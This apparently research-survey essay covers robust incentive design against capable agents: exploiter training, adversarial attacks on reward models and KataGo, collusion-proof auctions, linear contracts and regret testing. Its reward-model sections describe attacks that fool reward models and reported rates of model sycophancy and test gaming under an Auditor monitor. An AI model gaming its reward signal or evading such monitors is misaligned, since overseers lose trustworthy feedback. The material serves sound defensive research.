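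The league doesn't seem to have been necessary. At $c$ = 0.3 and 0.5, Savcı also trained the cooperators alongside one learning defector and alongside four. The league and both alternatives gave average ratios of about 1.2 to 1.5, with no statistically clear difference over five runs. In this game, it mattered whether the training exploiter learned, but not whether there was a population of them. A population might matter more in a richer game, where exploiters can find many unrelated tricks.

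The test defector was similar to those in the league. It had the same kind of network and learned the same way, but with 1,500 training updates instead of 1,000.

A much cruder exploiter, a script that always claims, did more damage. Against league-trained cooperators, it reached a ratio of 1.28 at $c$ = 0.3, rising to 3.93 at $c$ = 0.9. The cooperators protect themselves by contesting, which deters a defector whose choices depend on its future payoff. The learned defector therefore behaved well for three-quarters of the game and grabbed near the end, when little time remained for punishment. The script keeps claiming even when punished, and at $c$ = 0.9 a cooperator gets at most 0.05 of a unit per step from contesting it.

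But the ratio measures the defector's share, not how much it receives. Suppose $c$ = 0.9 and one cooperator contests every claim from the fifth step on. The script collects 4 units before the contests begin and 4.8 afterwards, while the other five agents get 4.8 between them. Its ratio is 3.9, yet its 8.8 units are about half of the 16.7 it would have received by cooperating. An exploiter trained to maximise its own payoff would avoid this strategy, so a designer who tests only with such exploiters could miss it.

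Larger coalitions were easier to resist. For this test, Savcı trained the cooperators with up to four defectors at a time. A lone defector reached ratios of 1.13 to 1.60, but groups of two or three sharing one policy never exceeded 1.11. This is partly because a larger group leaves fewer cooperators to take from, so even three defectors who took everything would have a ratio of only 2. The cooperators had also met groups of this size in training, so the result doesn't show that they could resist an unexpected coalition.

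The defence weakened when the same cooperators joined a larger team. In a team of 24 with $c$ = 0.9, a lone defector reached a ratio of 8.8, because one defector among many is harder to notice and can collect full units until the others respond.

Training also can't supply a defence that the rules don't allow. Savcı tried a rule that gives a contested unit to whichever claimer is already richest. Under that rule, a poor cooperator gains nothing by contesting, and the ratio was about 5.5 out of a possible 6.

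Some language models are still trained against a fixed opponent. In *Loyal Agents* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), models learn to negotiate without revealing private information, such as a client's budget, to an opponent that never learns. The trained 8B models leaked 31 to 44 percentage points less in single exchanges. Savcı's results suggest that an opponent trained specifically against these models might recover some of the information they withhold, although the two settings are very different.

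### An attacker for the reward model

Reward models give a more practical test, because a policy trained on the repaired model is itself a new exploiter. Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, trained an attacker to write answers that a reward model overrates. Their method, Adv-RM, uses a second reward model to help identify bad answers. If $R_1$ is the target's score and $R_2$ the second model's, the attacker receives

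$$R_1 - \lambda R_2$$

whenever $R_1$ is above the average score for ordinary answers to the same question, and a large penalty otherwise. With $\lambda$ between 8 and 12, the attacker does best by finding answers that the target likes and the second model strongly dislikes.

An exploiter doesn't have to be larger than the model it exploits. An attacker with 8 billion parameters could fool a reward model with 340 billion. In 79% of the pairs that people judged, the reward model scored the attacker's answer above an ordinary answer that the judges preferred. This reward model gave high scores to text without punctuation, while nonsense in the middle of a long answer could fool a reward model with 70 billion parameters.

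To repair a reward model, Bukharin and colleagues added about 1,000 pairs to its training data, each ranking an ordinary answer above an attack, and retrained the model from scratch. They then attacked the new model and repeated the process. After two rounds, the attack no longer worked. Policies trained on the repaired models kept improving on their starting point for two to three times as many steps as policies trained on ordinary ones. But their best quality was only slightly higher, and the procedure took three times as much computing.

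The final policy was no stronger than the attacker, since both started from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and used the same learning algorithm. An ordinary policy is a much weaker exploiter. In a synthetic test, Bukharin and colleagues trained one for three times the number of steps that gave the best result, and it fooled the reward model on only 8% of test questions, compared with 100% for the dedicated attacker. The experiment shows that training against a dedicated attacker helps against a weaker exploiter of the same size.

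### An auditor that watches the policy

Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, leave the reward model unchanged and train a separate network, the Auditor, to recognise exploits. A policy called the Hacker tries to earn high scores while avoiding detection by the Auditor. The Auditor uses the reward model's internal activations to estimate the probability $A$ that an answer is genuinely good. It also trains on stored earlier attacks that it had trouble detecting, so that it doesn't forget them.

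Beigi and colleagues then freeze the Auditor and train the final policy on

$$R \times A^{\gamma}$$

where $R$ is the reward model's score and $\gamma$ is 2 or 3. With $\gamma$ = 2, an answer that the Auditor considers 90% likely to be genuine keeps 81% of its score, and one it considers 20% likely keeps only 4%.

The table gives the results for Llama-3.1-8B. Sycophancy here means abandoning a correct answer when the user disagrees, and test gaming means passing programming tests without solving the problem.

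| Training | Sycophancy | Test gaming |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 34.1% | 3.8% |
| Ordinary reward model | 67.6% | 56.9% |
| Adv-RM | 47.6% | 36.4% |
| Reward model retrained on the Hacker's answers | 43.1% | 32.3% |
| Auditor | 36.4% | 18.4% |

The Auditor removed most of the added sycophancy and left the policy almost as helpful as ordinary training did. Test gaming also fell sharply but was still nearly five times as common as it had been before reinforcement learning.

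Again, the final policy and the training attacker started from the same model. Beigi and colleagues argue that freezing the Auditor is safe because ordinary training puts milder pressure on it than the Hacker did. That is plausible, but the final policy also gets more reward when it fools the Auditor. Its penalty for moving away from the starting model was half the Hacker's, although it also learned at half the rate. A larger policy, or one trained for much longer, could find answers with flaws that the frozen Auditor was not trained to detect.

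The Auditor's protection carried over to some new exploits better than others. In a separate comparison, the sycophancy rate was 72.4% with ordinary training, 42.1% with an Auditor trained only on overlong answers, and 38.4% with one trained on sycophancy itself. But the Auditor trained on sycophancy reduced test gaming only from 61.3% to 48.2%, while one trained on test gaming reduced it to 19.6%.

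### Longer searches and new edits

In *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026) gave the attackers in their tests far more computing power than the attackers in training. They trained 3B reward models on several kinds of altered text, with each edit made in a single step. In the test, an attacker tried to edit a bad answer until the reward model scored it above a good one. It could try 256 versions at each of up to 512 steps, or about 131,000 in all.

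| Kind of edit | Used in training? | Success, ordinary model | Success, trained model | Average steps, ordinary model | Average steps, trained model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Changes to characters and words | Yes | 93.3% | 62.7% | 98 | 276 |
| Swaps guided by the reward model's gradients | Yes | 95.3% | 64.7% | 94 | 272 |
| Plausible swaps proposed by a language model | No | 99.3% | 97.0% | 49 | 83 |

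Training substantially reduced the success of familiar edits, even though the attackers searched much longer than before. Against the unfamiliar swaps, the attacker needed about 70% more steps but still nearly always succeeded. An attacker who can only search briefly might give up before then, so the training could still be useful. But the results show that a designer could easily overestimate a defence by testing it with too short a search.

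The same paper comes closest to testing a new action, in this case inserting sentences rather than only swapping words. Tamber and colleagues tried this on rerankers, which are models that sort search results by relevance. Inserting an unrelated sentence into a relevant passage raised its score 21.1% of the time. Training against gradient-guided swaps left the rate essentially unchanged at 21.8%, while training on inserted sentences reduced it to 0.2%. The flaw was easy to repair once the designers had thought of the action, but training against a different action didn't help.

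Tamber and colleagues also trained 8B policies on 8B reward models. When a language model compared the policies' outputs, policies trained on the more robust reward models won about 46% of comparisons, lost 39% to 43%, and tied the rest. This is a small gain, and here too the policy was no larger than its reward model.

### Beating a superhuman Go program

The board game Go provides a harsher test, because researchers can train a new adversary against each defence. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) trained adversaries against a fixed copy of KataGo, one of the strongest Go programs. The adversaries won more than 97% of games against it at superhuman settings.

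The adversaries won by luring KataGo into a blunder, not by being better at Go in any ordinary sense. In the best-known attack, KataGo builds a ring of stones, wrongly evaluates it as safe, and lets the adversary surround and capture it. Human experts learned to use the attack without a computer's help. KataGo had become superhuman by playing enormous numbers of games against itself, but those games rarely produce the positions that this attack depends on.

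Tseng and colleagues (2024) tested three defences in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*. They trained KataGo on hand-built positions resembling the attack, trained it repeatedly against new adversaries, and replaced its network with a different architecture. Some defences stopped the earlier attacks, but all of them failed against a new adversary trained to beat the defended program. Most of the reliable new attacks were variations on the same ring. So even repeated training against one family of exploits didn't teach the program to handle the whole family.

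The next table arranges the tests roughly by how far the new exploiters went beyond those in training.

| What was new about the exploiter | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Random seed, and slightly more training | Savcı, newly trained defector | Ratio of 1.2–1.5, against 1.9–2.2 after training on a fixed defector |
| Preferences, or more random behaviour | Zhao and colleagues, tax simulation | Little better than ordinary co-training outside the validation setting |
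| Aim, with the same starting model | Bukharin and colleagues, final policy | Improvement lasted 2–3 times as many steps |
| Aim, with the same starting model | Beigi and colleagues, final policy | Test gaming of 18% instead of 57% |
| Method, though a simpler one | Savcı, script that always claims | Ratio of 1.3–3.9 |
| Freshly trained attack on the defended system | Tseng and colleagues, Go | All three defences failed |
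| Much longer search | Tamber and colleagues, familiar edits | Success fell from 93–95% to 63–65% |
| Method, and a much longer search | Tamber and colleagues, unfamiliar swaps | Success fell from 99% to 97% |
| Action | Tamber and colleagues, inserted sentences after training on swaps | No improvement |
| Larger model | None of these studies | Unknown |

### How much does Go tell a designer?

Go is a zero-sum game, so an adversary that tries to win is also looking for the defender's worst result. In incentive design, an agent that maximises its own payoff may overlook behaviour that would hurt the designer more, as Savcı's trained defectors overlooked constant claiming. Exploiter training can therefore miss serious problems even when it finds the most profitable strategy.

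The size of the loss differs too, since a Go program can lose a whole game to one trick, while a taxpayer who finds a flaw in a form may gain $3. A 97% win rate against a tax system would be alarming only if each win cost a lot, and a designer can often limit that cost, for example by capping the amount anyone can claim.

Unlike KataGo, a designer can also choose an easier game. A seller can replace a complicated learned auction with Vickrey's, in which no single bidder can profit by lying, and accept a little less revenue. The Go results are most relevant to designs that are too complicated for anyone to check every case, such as neural auctions and reward models.

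In other ways, Go is easier to defend than a real incentive design. Its rules are fixed, two players can't collude against a third, and nobody can invent a new kind of move. Perfect play exists in principle, even if training hasn't found it, whereas a designer may be looking for something that doesn't exist, such as an auction that always gives bundles of items to the people who value them most and that bidders can't exploit by using false names.

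Exploiters also benefit from practice. The Go adversaries could play an unlimited number of games against a fixed copy of KataGo. An advertiser that bids thousands of times a day can experiment like that, unlike a taxpayer who files one return a year. So can a policy during reinforcement learning, which may submit millions of answers to the same reward model.

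## Which guarantees do not depend on how capable the agents are, and what do they cost?

In Vickrey's auction, no false bid ever earns a bidder more than an honest one, so an agent gains nothing by searching better for a profitable false bid, reasoning more deeply about its rivals, or learning their bids in advance. Li (2017) notes in *Obviously Strategy-Proof Mechanisms* that one benefit of dominant strategies is that bidders have no reason to waste money on spying.

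But the guarantee covers a narrower game than real agents play. Li notes that the theory treats the mechanism as the agents' entire interaction, so one agent can't pay another afterwards or damage their property. It also assumes that agents have only the actions in the model, that the auction happens once and that each bidder has one name. These last two assumptions fail when a seller uses today's bids to set tomorrow's reserve price or someone bids from two e-mail addresses.

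Repetition can make collusion profitable even if the seller never learns anything. Suppose Ana and Ben meet in Vickrey's auction every day, and the day's painting is always worth $10 to Ana and $9 to Ben. If both are honest, Ana gains $1 a day and Ben gains nothing. If they take turns bidding zero, Ana gains $10 every other day and Ben gains $9 on the days between. Ana could break the arrangement by outbidding Ben on his day, but she would gain only $1 and lose her own free paintings. The arrangement doesn't require them to exchange any money.

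### What it costs to rule out collusion

Goldberg and Hartline (2004), in *Collusion-Resistant Mechanisms for Single-Parameter Agents*, looked for designs in which no group of agents can gain by lying, even if its members can pay one another. In their setting, each agent wants one thing and privately knows how much it values that thing. Posted prices, meaning take-it-or-leave-it offers that don't depend on anyone's bid, are the only designs that prevent every pair of agents from gaining this way.

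The proof shows that Ana's bid can't be allowed to affect Ben. Imagine raising her bid from $0 to $10 in a thousand steps of one cent. If her true value is at the bottom of a step, bidding one step too high costs her at most one cent times the change in her chance of winning. Ben can't gain more than that from the step, or the pair would profit from the lie. Her chance of winning can rise by at most 1 over all the steps, so Ben's total gain is at most one cent. Smaller steps shrink this limit towards zero, and the same argument applied to lowering her bid shows that Ben can't lose when she raises it either.

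Posted prices also protect against collusion by larger groups, because no member's choice affects what another member gets. A designer must therefore give up as much to protect against pairs as to protect against everyone.

To see how much revenue that is, suppose Ana and Ben bid for one advertising slot, and its value to each of them is equally likely to be anything from $0 to $1. The table compares average revenue when both are honest with average revenue when they act together and share the gains.

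| Design | Honest bidders | Colluding bidders |
|---|---|---|
| Second-price auction, no reserve | 33.3 cents | 0 cents |
| Second-price auction, 50-cent reserve | 41.7 cents | 37.5 cents |
| Price of 57.7 cents for both, with a random draw if both accept | 38.5 cents | 38.5 cents |
| Price of 50 cents for one bidder, chosen in advance | 25.0 cents | 25.0 cents |

Compared with the best auction for honest bidders, offering both bidders a fixed price of 57.7 cents costs the seller 3.2 cents if they are honest and earns it an extra 1.0 cent if they collude. So the seller should prefer the fixed price only if it thinks the probability of collusion is above about 76%. *Auction design in the presence of collusion* (2008) explains that colluding bidders limit revenue in this way because, for any outcome they want, they choose the bids that cost them least in total, and so behave like a single buyer.

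Only the last design in the table meets Goldberg and Hartline's condition. When both bidders get the same offer, Ben can still pay Ana to refuse it so that he avoids the random draw. This collusion is harmless to the seller, who receives 57.7 cents either way. Meeting the strict condition rules it out too, but costs the seller another 13.5 cents.

A seller who knows less about buyers can lose much more. In an example from Goldberg and Hartline's proof, everyone puts the same value on a digital product, but the seller doesn't know that value. The chance that it is at least $v$ dollars is $1/v$, up to a maximum of $100. A price of $p$ then sells with probability $1/p$, so every price from $1 to $100 earns an average of $1 per person. A seller who knew the value would earn an average of $1 + \ln 100$, or about $5.61. Bids from other buyers would reveal the value, but a posted price can't depend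 on them.

Many designers settle for group strategyproofness, which is easier to achieve because it requires only that no group can benefit one member without hurting another. For example, a seller can approach buyers in a fixed order and base each price on earlier buyers' answers. But this guarantee is weak when members can compensate one another. In Goldberg and Hartline's example, 100 people share a $100 cost. One values the product at $0.99, 98 value it at $1, and the last values it at $100. The standard cost-sharing rule sells to the largest group whose members will all pay an equal share. If everyone is honest, only the last person buys, paying $100 and gaining nothing. If the first person bids $1 instead, all 100 buy at $1 each. The first person loses one cent and the last gains $99, so the last can persuade the first to lie with a small bribe.

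The same paper offers a compromise for products that can be copied without limit. The seller lists some possible prices, each double the one before, and counts how many people bid at least each price. The seller then rounds each count down to the nearest point on a scale with a random starting position and points a factor $c$ apart, and charges everyone the listed price for which price times rounded count is highest. A small group of bidders can rarely change a rounded count by lying, and a group that can't lower the price has nothing to gain from lying.

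With $c = 2$ and 1,000 people bidding at least a given price, ten colluders have a 2.9% chance of being able to change the rounded count at that price. This chance rises with the number of colluders but not with their skill. The seller collects at least a quarter of what the best single price would have earned. Setting $c = 1.1$ raises that minimum to 45% but also raises the colluders' chance to 21%.

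If colluders can also pass goods to one another, offering different people different prices stops working, because the group will trade through whichever member gets the best price. *Collusion-proof mechanisms for multi-unit procurement* finds that a buyer who needs many identical units must then offer its suppliers a fixed price per unit.

### A share of the output

Prices fixed in advance protect a seller against agents who coordinate. An employer may instead face workers who discover ways of working that nobody has thought of. Carroll (2015), in *Robustness and Linear Contracts*, showed that paying workers a fixed share of output gives the employer a guarantee that holds even then.

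Let $y$ be output and $s$ the agent's share. Suppose the agent knows some way of working that gives her an average payoff of $U$, after subtracting the cost of her effort. She will switch to a new action only if it gives her at least as much. If the new action costs her $c$, which can't be negative, then

$$s\,\mathbb{E}[y] \;\ge\; s\,\mathbb{E}[y] - c \;\ge\; U$$

Average output is therefore at least $U/s$, and the employer, who keeps the rest, gets at least

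$$\frac{1-s}{s}\,U$$

Suppose a shop pays a saleswoman one third of what she brings in. Her usual approach brings in $900 a week and takes effort that she values at $100, so she gains $200 and the shop keeps $600. If she then finds a trick that takes no effort, she will use it only if it brings in at least $600 a week, since a third of anything less is under $200. The shop's income may therefore fall when she becomes more capable, but the shop will still keep at least $400 a week, whatever the trick is.

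A bonus gives the shop a weaker guarantee than a fixed share of sales does. Suppose the shop instead pays $300 in any week when sales reach $600. The saleswoman's usual approach earns both sides the same as before. But an effortless trick that brings in exactly $600 two weeks out of three, and nothing in the third, would also give her $200 a week on average, and leave the shop only $200. Carroll proves that no single contract of any shape has a better guarantee than the best linear one. The employer knows only that the agent's payoff has a floor, and a fixed share is the most direct way to turn that into a floor for the employer.

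The best share for a known action is $\sqrt{c/\mathbb{E}[y]}$, which is one third here. A half share would guarantee the shop $350, and a quarter share $375. *Randomization is Optimal in the Robust Principal-Agent Problem* (Kambhampati, 2022) later showed that choosing at random between linear contracts gives a strictly better guarantee whenever the best single contract pays a positive share. Carroll's contract is therefore the best only among non-random contracts.

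The guarantee is expensive partly because the agent can't be paid less than zero. If the saleswoman could pay the shop $800 in advance and keep all the revenue from her sales, the shop would get $800 whatever she did, and she would bear all the risk. Carroll's model doesn't allow this, and neither do most jobs.

It also assumes that undesirable actions don't benefit the agent directly. If the saleswoman could use the shop's time for private work worth $150 to her, she would need only $50 from sales to be as well off as before. The shop's guarantee would drop from $400 to $100, and with private work worth $200 it would disappear. Carroll says the model doesn't suit cases where the agent might be able to steal all the output.

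Most importantly for automated agents, the employer has to measure output correctly. If the saleswoman can record $600 of sales that never happened, the shop loses the $200 it pays her. The inequality still holds for recorded sales, but not for real ones. A reward model's score can also be wrong, so making a policy's reward proportional to that score guarantees nothing about the true quality of its answers.

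The argument also holds only if the agent can find the action worth $U$. A saleswoman who overlooks her usual approach might bring in less than $600, so in this respect a weaker agent is riskier.

### When people misplay a truthful auction

Truthful auctions also have trouble with weak agents, who may not realise that bidding honestly is their best choice. In an ascending clock auction, the price rises steadily and each bidder decides when to leave. The last bidder left wins and pays the price at which the final rival dropped out. For bidders who know their own values, choosing when to leave is equivalent to choosing a bid in Vickrey's auction, yet people do much better with the clock.

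Li explains the difference with a stricter condition. A strategy is obviously dominant if, at every point where an agent could first depart from it, the best possible result of departing is no better than the worst possible result of sticking to it. A design is obviously strategy-proof if every agent has an obviously dominant strategy.

Suppose Ana values a painting at $100. In a sealed-bid auction, a bid of $110 might win it for $40, while a bid of $100 might lose. To see that $110 is no better, she has to compare the two bids case by case and notice that whenever $110 wins at $40, so does $100. In a clock auction, she doesn't need that comparison. If the price has reached $70, leaving gives her nothing, and staying until $100 can't leave her worse off than that. Once the price passes $100, staying can lose her money but can't gain her any.

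Li tested this with 144 students in groups of four. In sealed-bid auctions, the second-highest bid differed from the second-highest value by an average of $8.04 over the first five rounds and $4.99 over the next five. In clock auctions, the differences were $3.19 and $1.77. He also had students choose among four cash prizes in order of priority. When they submitted ranked lists, 36% of games ended differently than they would have with honest choices, compared with 7% when they took turns picking a prize. In a single round with prizes twelve times larger, the rates were 40% and 8%, so low stakes don't fully explain the mistakes.

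Language models show a similar pattern. Zhu, Shah and Parkes (2026), in *Engineering Simplicity*, tested four older models, chosen because they still make mistakes. In sealed-bid auctions with values from $0 to $49, Gemma 3 27B bid $5.30 below its value on average and GPT-4o bid $3.30 below. In clock auctions, these gaps shrank to $0.30 and $0.50. Explaining to the models why it is safe to bid their true value also helped, but prompting them to think about opponents' beliefs made play worse overall. A little strategic reasoning can evidently lead to worse bids when outwitting opponents brings no advantage.

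Zhu and colleagues report that more capable models already play almost truthfully, which leaves little for a simpler format to improve. In Shah, Zhu and colleagues (2025), *LLM Bidders Preserve the Mechanism-Level Orderings of Human Bidders*, the reasoning model GPT-5-mini bid almost exactly as theory predicts in private-value auctions, while the small Llama-3-8B made errors several times larger than people's. Theory predicts honest bids in a truthful auction, so that design works better as the bidders improve, whereas in a first-price auction the same skill leads them to bid below their value.

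Better bidding may reduce a seller's revenue. Shah and colleagues note that people tend to bid too much in second-price auctions, while most of the models that made errors bid too little. If a seller's human customers hand their bidding to a capable program, the seller may therefore lose the revenue that came from overbidding.

Obvious strategy-proofness also limits what a designer can achieve. Li proves that no obviously strategy-proof design can carry out top trading cycles, a standard method for swapping houses, when there are three or more owners. In return, the condition protects agents against a dishonest designer. A seller who has read Ana's sealed bid of $100 can invent a rival bid of $99, but a seller running a clock auction doesn't know how high she will go. Li shows that obviously strategy-proof designs can achieve exactly the outcomes a designer can deliver by making each agent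 only promises whose breach that agent could detect.

### Turning almost truthful into truthful

Many searches produce designs with small but nonzero regret. A designer can avoid this by using a network that is truthful by construction, or try to repair the finished design.

Small regrets are worth repairing because they can lead to much larger losses for the designer. Suppose a theatre charges $100 for a seat and $200 for a box. Three quarters of its customers value a seat at $100 and have no use for a box. The others value a box at $200 and a seat at $102, so they gain $2 by buying a seat instead of a box. If they do, the theatre loses $100 on each of them, or $25 per customer on average. Cutting the price of a box to $198 removes their incentive to switch and costs the theatre an average of 50 cents per customer.

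*Welfare-Preserving ε-BIC to BIC Transformation with Negligible Revenue Loss* (Conitzer, Feng and colleagues, 2020) turns this kind of repair into a general method. The method lists each agent's possible "types", such as the values a bidder might have, and notes which types would gain by imitating which others. If some types form a circle in which each would gain by imitating the next, the method gives each one the treatment it prefers, adjusting for how common each type is. Otherwise it cuts the price for a type that still gains by lying, and for any type that would then want to imitate it. It repeats these steps until no type gains by lying.

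The method doesn't reduce the total value that agents receive, and it lowers the seller's revenue by at most $\varepsilon$ times the total number of types, where $\varepsilon$ is the largest regret. This bound is useful for the theatre but not for large auctions. With three bidders, ten items and only two possible values per item, there are 3,072 types. At RegretNet's measured regret of 0.00162, the bound would allow a loss of 4.98 out of total revenue of 5.54.

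Designers of neural auctions usually measure regret as an average over types. If one customer in a thousand can gain $50 by lying, the average is only 5 cents. But removing that incentive may take a $50 discount, which many other customers might then try to claim. Conitzer and colleagues prove that when some types are more common than others, no method can always remove a small average regret from a design while preserving total value and losing little revenue.

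Their method also requires knowing what each type would receive and pay on average, given how likely the other agents are to have each type. *An Efficient ε-BIC to BIC Transformation and Its Application to Black-Box Reduction* (Cai, Oikonomou and colleagues, 2019) gives a method that needs only random samples of agents' types, provided that agents can opt out. Its revenue loss is at most of the order of $n\sqrt{\varepsilon}$ for $n$ agents, so reducing the regret $\varepsilon$ a hundredfold reduces this bound only tenfold. If agents can't opt out, the designer needs the full distribution of types.

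Cai and colleagues build on a method in which the mechanism, in effect, chooses the best lie for the agent and charges for that choice. If the mechanism estimates the average value of each lie from samples, even a tiny error can change which lie it picks and give the agent a new reason to misreport. Cai and colleagues instead use the samples to make random choices with exactly the right probabilities, without estimating those averages.

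Both conversions achieve only Bayesian truthfulness. They protect a designer against agents who search harder for a lie, but not against agents who can forecast one another's bids, as Ana did in the half-price auction.

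## How can a designer test for agents stronger than any available?

There are proofs for a posted price or a fixed share of output, but no comparable proof for a typical reward model or a neural auction for several items. Designers of these last two have to rely on tests, but the agents that matter most may not exist yet.

### Keeping the strongest agents out of the search

The easiest test to run is a capability sweep. The designer keeps the design fixed, trains agents of increasing capability against it, and plots the designer's outcome at each level. Capability can mean network size, training time, search steps or the number of periods an agent plans ahead. These can increase separately, so each needs its own curve. A falling curve is a warning even if every outcome on it is still acceptable.

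The designer should also keep the strongest available agents out of the search and test the finished design on them once. If the search uses only small and medium agents, large ones can stand in for agents that nobody has built. But a search that included the large agents might have found a better design.

Using the held-out agents repeatedly spoils the test. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, show how quickly this can happen with ordinary data. They generated 10,000 training records and 10,000 held-out records, each with random values for 10,000 variables and a label chosen by coin flip. No rule can predict such labels more than 50% of the time. An analyst then kept only the variables that correlated with the label in the same direction in both sets, and combined the 500 with the strongest correlations into a prediction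 rule. The rule scored over 63% on the held-out records but only about 50% on fresh ones.

A designer who repeatedly tests a design on the held-out agents and adjusts it is in effect tuning it to those agents, because the adjustments the designer keeps are the ones that suit them. The adversarially trained tax may be an example, since its only large advantage over the tax from ordinary co-training was with the workers that Zhao and colleagues had used to choose among their taxes.

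Reusing a held-out test weakens it by an amount that depends on how much the answers reveal. Suppose a bad design has a one-in-a-million chance of passing the final test if the designer knows nothing about the held-out agents. Ten pass-or-fail answers have 1,024 possible histories, and the designer could react differently to each, so Dwork and colleagues' argument limits the chance to 1,024 in a million. After twenty answers, the limit exceeds 100% and guarantees nothing. But if the test stops answering once a second design fails, only 21 histories of twenty answers allow another test, and the limit is 21 in a million.

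They also give a method that reveals less about the held-out data. If a training result roughly matches the held-out one, the method only confirms the match. Otherwise, it gives the held-out result with random noise added. In the coin-flip experiment, this prevented the false 63% figure. But the method needs a large random sample, and a designer may have only three or four strong agents, perhaps all from similar training. With so few, it is safer to use the final test only once.

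### Giving the attacker unfair advantages

A designer who can't get a more capable agent can make the task easier for an ordinary one. In the half-price auction, Ana profited by working out that her rival would bid $20. A test bidder doesn't need her skill if the designer shows it the rival's bid.

| What a stronger agent might do | What the designer can give a test agent |
|---|---|
| Search better | More steps and starting points, and the design's code |
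| Predict its rivals | The rivals' actual bids |
| Plan further ahead | A payoff that covers many rounds, including the design's later changes |
| Collude | Control of several agents, and their combined payoff |
| Find new actions | A second name, borrowed votes or a way to send messages |

Research on games has a standard measure for such attacks. If $v$ is what a player would get when both sides play perfectly, and $u(\sigma,\tau)$ is what strategy $\sigma$ gets against an opponent's strategy $\tau$, the exploitability of $\sigma$ is

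$$\text{ex}(\sigma) = \max_{\tau}\,\big[v - u(\sigma,\tau)\big]$$

In a game as large as Go, it is impossible to compute the most that any opponent could win against a program. Timbers, Bard and colleagues (2022), in *Approximate Exploitability*, estimate it by training an opponent, the exploiter. They freeze the program under test, which turns the game into a single-player problem, and train the exploiter by reinforcement learning. The exploiter also uses the frozen program's policy to look ahead and, in card games, to work out which cards the program probably holds.

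The result is a lower bound. The trained exploiter is only one of the strategies in the maximum, so a better one may do more damage but the true figure can't be smaller. (Chance can still distort the measurement if there are too few games.)

Their tests on Go show how loose the bound can be. They used two programs that learned to evaluate positions in different ways. The first won about 77% of its games against the second, but the exploiter beat the first in roughly 40% of games and the second in only 20%. A designer who chose by head-to-head results would have picked the more exploitable program. The researchers then trained the exploiter in stages, first against an opponent that looked ahead very little and then against progressively stronger versions. Its win rate rose to around 90% because it was better trained, so the earlier figures had greatly underestimated the weakness.

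More options don't always help an imperfect exploiter. An older, hand-built method won 763 thousandths of a big blind (the larger forced bet) per hand from the poker program Slumbot when it could choose among 56 bet sizes throughout. When researchers limited it to checking or calling in the first two rounds, it won 3,763. Timbers and colleagues' exploiter, which had fewer bet sizes but no such limit, won 1,259 from a reconstruction of the same program. A larger strategy set can reduce the regret that a poor search finds, even though it can't reduce the agent's true regret.

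Testing the exploiter first on opponents with known weaknesses therefore makes sense. Against simple poker strategies, such as always calling, Timbers and colleagues' exploiter achieved at least 77% of the estimated best possible result. An auction designer could run the misreport search on an auction where the winner pays her own bid, and check that it finds Ana's $19.

The exploiter's progress during training also indicates how hard a design is to exploit. In a miniature version of poker, a perfect opponent can exploit a strategy that always folds and a partly trained one almost equally, but the exploiter had more difficulty beating the partly trained one. Two designs with the same final regret may likewise require very different amounts of skill to exploit.

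Testing with a privileged attacker can also overstate the danger, so when the attacker finds a large exploit, the designer still has to ask whether a real agent could carry it out.

### Putting an upper limit on regret

Exact certificates limit what any liar could gain at the values they check, but they are practical only for small auctions. Balcan, Sandholm and Vitercik (2019), in *Estimating Approximate Incentive Compatibility*, offer a statistical alternative. They define $\gamma$ as the most that any agent could gain from any lie, on average over the other agents' values. With $N$ samples of those values, they estimate it as

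$$\hat\gamma = \max_{(\theta,\hat\theta)\in G}\ \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\Big[u(\theta,\hat\theta,\theta_{-i}^{(j)}) - u(\theta,\theta,\theta_{-i}^{(j)})\Big]$$

Here $\theta$ is the agent's true value, $\hat\theta$ is the value it reports, and $\theta_{-i}^{(j)}$ are the other agents' values in sample $j$. The finite list $G$ contains the pairs to try.

A coarse list can miss profitable lies, as Ana's simpler bidding programs did, especially when rival bids are close together. For example, if the winner pays her own bid and the sampled rival bids are all between $77.50 and $85, trying only multiples of $25 reveals no gain for Ana, even though a bid just above $85 would earn her almost $15. Balcan and colleagues prove that an evenly spaced grid works for several common auctions if bidders' values aren't too concentrated.

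Even a search through every possible lie needs a margin for the luck of the sample. When payoffs lie between −1 and 1, the margin is

$$2\sqrt{\frac{2d}{N}\ln\frac{eN}{d}} + 2\sqrt{\frac{1}{2N}\ln\frac{2n}{\delta}}$$

where $n$ is the number of agents, $\delta$ the permitted chance of error, and $d$ a measure of how complicated the payoffs can be. Suppose $n = d = 5$ and $\delta$ is 5%. The margin is then 0.22 with 10,000 samples and 0.026 with a million. For payoffs between −$100 and $100, that is about $22 and $2.60, before any allowance for gaps in the grid.

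Unlike a trained exploiter, this method gives an upper limit that covers lies nobody has tried, so an agent can't exceed it by getting better at finding lies. But the limit covers only false reports from a known range of values, made by one agent while the others are honest. It also assumes that agents' values are independent and that the samples show their true values, but an auction that rewards lying may have only false bids on record.

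The average over rivals also leaves out gains like Ana's in the half-price auction, which came from knowing a rival's exact bid. Balcan and colleagues exclude dominant-strategy truthfulness because no sample of values can establish what happens in the worst case.

The American government bought back broadcasting licences in an auction that some people had called obviously truthful. But many owners held several stations and could manipulate the auction. A test that treated each station as a separate bidder would have missed this.

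### Watching for unusual behaviour

A designer can keep testing after deployment by comparing new agents with ones that behaved acceptably. Pan and colleagues built a benchmark for this. A detector receives one trusted policy, which people have checked, and must identify the harmful policies in a collection trained on flawed rewards, without access to the true reward.

Their detectors compare the probabilities that the two policies give to each action in the same situations. They use two standard measures of the difference, Jensen–Shannon and Hellinger, and take either the average over a run or the range from smallest to largest. The table shows how often a detector would score a random harmful policy as more unusual than a random acceptable one, where guessing would give 50%.

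| Setting and flaw in the reward | Policies (harmful) | Average, Jensen–Shannon | Average, Hellinger | Range, Hellinger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merging traffic, wrong weights | 10 (7) | 81.0% | 81.0% | 76.2% |
| Merging traffic, speed measured only near the merge | 16 (9) | 74.6% | 74.6% | 57.1% |
| Merging traffic, speed instead of journey time | 23 (7) | 52.7% | 55.4% | 71.4% |
| Traffic bottleneck, wrong weights | 12 (9) | 88.9% | 88.9% | 74.1% |
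| Epidemic, political cost left out | 13 (6) | 45.2% | 59.5% | 88.1% |

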